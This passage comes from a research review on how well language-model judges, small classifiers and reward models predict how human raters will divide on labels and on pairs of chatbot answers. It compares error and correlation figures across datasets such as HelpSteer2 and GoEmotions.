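Training on shares did not help the classifier find divisive comments. The entropy of its forecasts ranked a randomly chosen contested comment above a randomly chosen clear one only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kohli's DeBERTa classifier did become much better at ranking ChaosNLI items by disagreement after training on shares. One reason for the difference may be that 100 people rated each ChaosNLI item but only five voted on each comment, which makes entropy a noisy measure of how divisive a comment is. Nearly all the Instagram comments were also disputed, so there were fewer clear cases to distinguish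 from them.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a model that predicts a distribution of scores for an answer. On data with repeated human ratings, the predicted distributions had several peaks more often when people disagreed more. This suggests that the shape of the distribution reflects disagreement, though a distribution with several peaks can still get the vote percentages wrong.

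### Small classifiers against prompted judges

A developer with several thousand human ratings could also train a small classifier instead of using a language model judge. Ni and colleagues trained two, ModernBERT and DeBERTa-V3, to predict the share of annotators who chose a label. They used 2,000 items each for hate speech and emotions, and 1,250 for chatbot answers.

The table compares the better of the two classifiers with the best prompted model, using stated percentages. Figures are average errors in percentage points.

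| Dataset | Random items, classifier | Random items, prompted | Contested items, classifier | Contested items, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab Hate Corpus | 11.5 | 13.5 | 24.6 | 17.0 |
| GoEmotions, positive | 17.8 | 20.1 | 14.8 | 17.8 |
| GoEmotions, negative | 16.8 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 15.9 |
| GoEmotions, ambiguous | 18.6 | 23.0 | 13.8 | 15.6 |

The classifiers' lead is probably larger than it looks. The prompted figures are the best of 30 combinations of model size, reasoning and examples, chosen after seeing the test results, while the classifier figures are the best of two. DeBERTa also ranked random items by disagreement better than any prompted model on all four tasks. On hate speech, its variance correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best prompted model.

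The classifiers did worse on contested hate speech, where even the average prompted model had a smaller error. This may be because few annotators call a typical Gab post hateful, so a classifier trained on random posts learns to predict low shares of hateful votes. Such predictions work well for ordinary posts but badly for posts chosen for being contested. On HelpSteer2, by contrast, the classifiers did worse than the prompted models on random items and better on contested ones.

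Ni and colleagues conclude that human labels are very valuable for this task. The prompted models had at most five rated examples, so the comparison does not show that small classifiers are better than language models in general. A language model trained on the same 2,000 items might do better than both the classifiers and the prompted models.

### New tasks and new raters

Most of these tests used new items from the same datasets as the training items. This favors trained models, which can learn how a particular group uses a particular set of labels. Such tests don't show whether a judge trained on summaries, for example, could predict how people will divide on jokes.

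*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer more directly. The researchers compiled data from more than 40 sources, including survey answers, chat preferences and subjective ratings, and trained three open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, on part of it. Each training text describes a task and then lists several answers, often from the same person. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the earlier answers, so training requires only individual answers. The test tasks came from sources that the researchers had left out of training.

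On five multiple-choice test tasks, the trained models had a lower logarithmic loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy was unchanged in ten comparisons, higher in three and lower in two. Training therefore mostly improved how the models spread probability across the answers, rather than which answer they ranked first.

One of these tasks was predicting individual users' preferences in Chatbot Arena. Training reduced the loss from 1.47–1.76 for the base models to 1.34–1.43. But Chatbot Arena normally offers four choices (A, B, a tie or both bad), and giving each a probability of 25% would give a loss of 1.39. If the test kept all four, the trained models' forecasts were hardly better than an even split.

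There is even less evidence about new groups of raters. Bisharat and colleagues scored their irony classifier separately against men's and women's votes, but both groups had also contributed to the training data. The majority label differed between men and women on 26% of items. Compared with a corrected majority-trained classifier, training on vote shares improved the Brier score slightly for both groups, from 0.212 to 0.205 for men and from 0.249 to 0.244 for women, but did not narrow the gap between them.

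Part of that gap could be sampling noise, if fewer women rated each item or their votes were more divided. But a classifier that gives one forecast per item cannot match both groups when they vote differently. To predict each group's split, it would need the group as an input and training votes that record who cast them.

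## Can a judge tell which comparisons of chatbot answers will divide people?

Disagreement is especially hard to predict on pairs of chatbot answers like the carpet pair. When Ni and colleagues had models state percentages, the best variance correlation was 0.23 on pairs from HelpSteer2, compared with 0.46 on hate speech. The small classifiers they trained on human votes reached only 0.003 and 0.020 on the HelpSteer2 pairs.

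### What makes these comparisons hard

Raters of hate speech get guidelines on what to look for, but raters of chatbot answers usually have to say which answer is better overall. On the carpet pair, each rater has to decide whether a warning about testing the vinegar is worth reading six more steps. Two people can agree that B is more careful and A is quicker to read, and still vote differently.

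Raters' explanations may not reveal these trade-offs, because raters probably don't mention everything that affects their choice. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that only 5.9% of raters' written justifications mentioned style, after guidance to focus on substance. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that formatting played a part in 32% of the HelpSteer2 disagreements they sorted by hand, though the two figures cover different samples.

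The average preference for a pair can be zero because every rater finds the two answers equally good, or because half of the raters strongly prefer each answer, which makes the pair highly divisive. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted a pair as diverging only if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Raters strongly preferred opposite answers on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

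People also change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. A rater who has an 80% chance of picking one answer each time would repeat a choice that often, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is small, but some of the split on a typical pair may come from people who could have voted either way.

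Finally, dataset developers often remove disagreement before releasing their data. According to *HelpSteer2* (2024), up to five people rated each answer, but the developers kept only the three ratings that agreed most. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes the same filter for pairs, and also drops a pair if the remaining three raters still disagree strongly. Some disagreement survives because the filter considers how strongly people prefer an answer as well as which one they chose. If it considered only their choice, every pair with five votes would become unanimous, since at least three of the five always choose the same answer. Researchers who want to predict splits need the individual ratings from before this filtering.

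### Why were the correlations so low?

The table gives variance correlations from Ni and colleagues on randomly chosen items. For the prompted models, it gives the best result across all model sizes, kinds of reasoning and prompts.

| Task | Best prompted model | ModernBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers (HelpSteer2) | 0.230 | 0.003 | 0.020 |
| Hate speech | 0.461 | 0.426 | 0.554 |
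| Positive emotions | 0.274 | 0.277 | 0.336 |
| Negative emotions | 0.444 | 0.487 | 0.530 |
| Ambiguous emotions | 0.183 | 0.249 | 0.289 |

With 1,000 pairs, a correlation of 0.23 is clearly above zero, while the two classifiers' results are indistinguishable from zero. But the average for the same kind of prompt was only 0.18.

#### Too few raters

Ni and colleagues used only pairs with at least four raters, and HelpSteer2 has at most five per pair. If the true share for B were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across pairs, even a judge that predicted every share exactly would have a variance correlation of only 0.53 with four raters and 0.60 with five. If more pairs are close to an even split, with shares following the curve 6p(1 − p), those limits fall to 0.41 and 0.47. Sampling noise therefore explains much of the distance between 0.23 and 1, but not all of it.

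It doesn't explain why the classifiers did so much better on hate speech, where many posts also had few raters. One likely reason is that most posts contain no hate speech, so any post with some hateful content is more likely to divide raters, and a classifier that recognizes such content will also find much of the disagreement. Pairs of answers have no comparable cue, because a strong preference for either answer means that raters agree.

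#### Classifiers that learned almost nothing

The two classifiers' failure to predict disagreement is weak evidence that it is unpredictable, because they could hardly predict the winner either. Their F1 scores for the majority label were 0.56 and 0.58, compared with 0.74 for the best prompted model. The classifiers also had less training data here than on the other tasks.

The results on contested pairs also suggest that ModernBERT and DeBERTa mostly predicted close to 50%. With four or five raters, a contested pair must have split 2–2 or 3–2, so always predicting 50% would be off by at most 10 points. ModernBERT was off by 9.4 points and DeBERTa by 10.9. The best prompted model was off by 18.0, so a model could beat it on these pairs by always predicting 50%, without using any information about the answers.

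#### A weak test

With four raters, the observed variance can take only three values, for splits of 4–0, 3–1 and 2–2. Only 2,467 of about 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs had four or more raters. If the developers requested extra ratings mainly when the first raters disagreed, the test contains too few clear cases, which would lower any judge's correlation.

Some disagreement about chatbot answers is evidently predictable, because the prompted models predicted it better than chance without training on these votes. GPT-4o's token probabilities were a similarly weak predictor on MT-Bench. A test with 20 or more raters per pair of answers would show how much of the remaining disagreement is predictable.

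### Corrected judges on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3

Training on more human ratings brings a judge closer to the votes, but comparisons remain difficult. Lyu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on HelpSteer2 ratings of single answers and on HelpSteer3 comparisons of code. For the comparisons, three raters chose from a six-step scale. The table gives the JS distance from the human ratings, calculated with natural logarithms.

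| Method | HelpSteer2, single answers | HelpSteer3, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.542 | 0.641 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.469 | 0.608 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.448 | 0.576 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.432 | 0.546 |

Steering, which adjusts the judge's activations, reduced the distance by 20% on single answers and 15% on pairs. The remaining distance on pairs, 0.546, was the largest of the 14 benchmarks. Part of this distance is noise from having only three votes per pair. If the rater population were evenly spread over four of the six steps, even a perfect forecast would have an average distance of about 0.42.

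The HelpSteer3 results also provide little evidence about the most divisive pairs, because the dataset's developers had already removed them. Neither result shows how well the corrected judge ranks pairs by disagreement.

### Do judges still pick a winner when people disagree?

A judge that could recognize divisive pairs might call more of them ties. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 using a prompt that allows ties, taken from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chatbot answers. The table gives the share of pairs on which the judge named a winner.

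| Human votes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreement on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| All diverging pairs | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge named a winner about as often when raters strongly preferred opposite answers as when they agreed. It called more ties when raters did, so it could recognize similar answers better than divisive ones. However, the prompt asked which answer was better, so the test doesn't show what the judge would have predicted if asked how raters would split.

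When raters disagreed about whether an answer that complied with a request was better than one that refused, the judge preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For ambiguous requests, it scored answers that covered several interpretations 8.5 out of 10 on average, and answers that asked for clarification 6.9.

Newer judges can be just as one-sided about style. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs in which one answer used markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, and the other used plain prose. They chose the formatted answer in 57% of their 60 votes. Four of the five model judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. Two raters are too few to establish how people would split on any one pair, but these four judges' consistent choices poorly match the raters' nearly even votes overall.

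#### Reward models that predict a spread

Zhang and colleagues also tested reward models, which score answers so that developers can train a chatbot to produce higher-scoring ones. Most reward models give each answer a single score, and a small gap between two scores should suggest a close vote. But these models ranked a strongly divisive pair as more divisive than a pair with high agreement only 40% to 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

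A reward model that predicts the distribution of an answer's ratings did better. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the individual HelpSteer2 ratings and measured how divisive an answer was by multiplying the predicted shares of 1s and 5s. An answer predicted to get 20% 1s and 30% 5s scores 0.06, while one predicted to get only 3s scores zero. This model ranked the divisive pair higher 65% of the time. It picked the preferred answer about as accurately as the single-score models did.

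They then used it to find the most divisive 5% of prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Of these 50 prompts, 21 led some chatbots to comply and others to refuse, and another 8 were underspecified. Both are plausible causes of disagreement, but Zhang and colleagues didn't check a random set of 50 prompts for comparison or collect new human votes.

Later work has tried to improve on this approach. One version describes opinions of each answer with a bell curve that has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The predicted share for B is then

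Φ((μ_B − μ_A) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 0.36 between the means and standard deviations of 1 give 60% for B, but so do a gap of 0.72 and standard deviations of 2. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that pairwise votes alone can't settle the scale of these numbers. They solve this with extra labels that show whether each answer clears a low and a high standard of quality. Their models did better than earlier ones on four datasets, including HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3.

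The ambiguity is less serious for predicting votes, because all the equivalent solutions give the same share for B. It matters when a developer wants to use σ to measure how divisive a single answer is. A bell curve may also be the wrong shape. *Diffusion Reward Models* reports that ratings often form clusters or opposing camps instead of varying around a single average.

### Agreement on qualities, disagreement on the winner

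If people mostly agree about an answer's qualities but care about them to different degrees, a judge could predict a split in two steps. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this idea in *JudgeProfile*. They had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of answers overall and on 87 qualities, such as clarity, detail and correctness. They excluded two models that favored an answer because of its position, and counted a comparison on a quality only if each judge gave the same reply with the answers in both orders.

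When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of these separate comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. For one pair of answers about home workouts, eight judges preferred one answer and eleven preferred the other. Yet all 19 found answer B more specific, and all 18 who replied consistently found answer A more insightful.

Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 pairs that had divided the models. Any two of them agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on the separate qualities 92.8% of the time. The researchers chose only two or three qualities for each pair, so agreement on everything that matters to people may be lower. Models also agreed much less often on some important qualities. When they chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time.

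For the carpet pair, a judge might first establish that B is more thorough and A is shorter. Forecasting the vote then requires information about how people weigh those qualities. If 60% of the population cares more about thoroughness than brevity, the forecast is 60% for B. If one answer were better on both qualities, the forecast would be close to unanimous, whatever weight people gave to each. People are therefore more likely to disagree about pairs that involve a trade-off.

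Cao and colleagues did not test such forecasts on human votes. They did fit weights that predicted each dataset's preferred answers from a judge's separate comparisons, which raised average accuracy from 66.5% to 72.0%. But one set of weights describes a typical preference, while a split depends on how the weights vary between people. When judges agreed on at least 20 qualities and conflicted on none, they still disagreed about the overall winner in 14.5% of cases, so the two-step method can miss some causes of disagreement.

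### Calibrated win probabilities on LMArena

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, usually collects one vote per comparison, yet its data can make a judge's probabilities more accurate on average. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, had eight judges rate both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria. They averaged the differences over the criteria and over both orders of the answers, then converted the resulting score gap s into a probability:

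p = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs)).

They fitted β to the human votes, leaving out ties. For Qwen3-32B, β was 0.50, so a one-point lead means a 62% chance of winning a vote and a four-point lead means 88%. Without the fit (β = 1), these figures would be 73% and 98%. Fitting β reduced this judge's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03.

Across the judges, larger score gaps went with more agreement with the human choice, from 53% for the smallest gaps to 85% for gaps above four points. Kargi and Salinas used the probabilities to estimate Elo ratings, which rank chatbots by how often they win. The average error across 55 chatbots fell from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points. For two evenly matched chatbots, this cuts the error in the estimated win rate from about 6.6 percentage points to 2.6.

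#### Why good averages can hide the splits

Suppose a judge gives answer B a 60% chance of winning on each of 100 pairs, one person votes on each pair, and B wins 60 of the votes. The judge looks perfectly calibrated, but very different populations could have produced that result.

| True preferences | Votes for B, one per pair | Pairs on which two raters would disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair splits 60/40 | about 60 | about 48 |
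| All prefer B on 60 pairs and A on 40 | about 60 | 0 |

In the second case, no pair is contested, and every forecast misses the actual split by at least 40 points. The forecasts are still correct as probabilities for someone who can't tell the pairs apart. For this judge, we couldn't distinguish the two cases by adding more pairs with one vote each, however many we added, but we could by collecting a second vote on each pair.

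Kargi and Salinas describe their probabilities as well calibrated for each instruction, but conclude that the uncertainty is calibrated for whole models, not individual instructions. They also say that the method doesn't account for ambiguous prompts. Leaving out ties also means that the probability applies only to people who pick a winner. If 30% of raters prefer B, 20% prefer A and 50% call a tie, the correct probability for B is 60%, although only 30% of raters voted for it.

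The same limit applies when developers test judges that learned from single votes, such as those Li and colleagues trained.

### Sending contested pairs to people

A judge that ranks pairs imperfectly can still help developers decide which ones to refer to human raters. Suppose 150 of 1,000 pairs are strongly divisive, the same proportion as in HelpSteer2, and the budget allows for 200 referrals. A missed referral is a divisive pair that no human reviews, and a needless referral is a clear pair sent for human review.

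The table compares four ways of choosing the 200 pairs. The middle rows show results for scores that rank a random divisive pair above a random clear one 65% or 80% of the time, assuming the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 ratings ranked the divisive pair higher 65% of the time.

| Method | Divisive pairs found | Missed referrals | Needless referrals |
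|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30 | 120 | 170 |
| Ranking right 65% of the time | 52 | 98 | 148 |
| Ranking right 80% of the time | 81 | 69 | 119 |
| Perfect ranking | 150 | 0 | 50 |

At 65%, the developer finds 22 more divisive pairs than random selection would, but still misses almost two-thirds of all divisive pairs. That may be acceptable for cleaning up a benchmark, but not for finding every request on which people disagree about safety.

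Without a fixed budget, the right number of referrals depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed referral is five times as bad as a needless one, the developer should refer any pair with more than a one-in-six chance of being divisive. This chance is different from the forecast split. A judge may forecast 60% for B because it has little information about the pair, so the developer should use rated pairs to check how often those with forecasts near 60% are divisive.

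One human vote isn't enough to settle a referred pair. Five votes on each of the 200 pairs would take 1,000 votes, and some contested pairs would still look unanimous. Another option is to collect two votes on every pair and refer the pairs where the votes differ. If the divisive pairs split 60/40 and the clear ones 95/5, this refers 72 divisive pairs and 81 clear ones. It beats the 65% ranking but requires 2,000 votes before any referral.

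None of these studies measured how many human ratings referral would save on comparisons of chatbot answers. The 38% to 39% gain that Lyu and colleagues found applies to estimating an average from randomly chosen items. In the example above, finding 52 divisive pairs would take about 347 referrals if the developer chose pairs at random and 200 with the 65% ranking, a saving of about 42%. A developer could measure the real saving by sending people some pairs that the judge flags and some random ones, then comparing the share of divisive pairs in each group.
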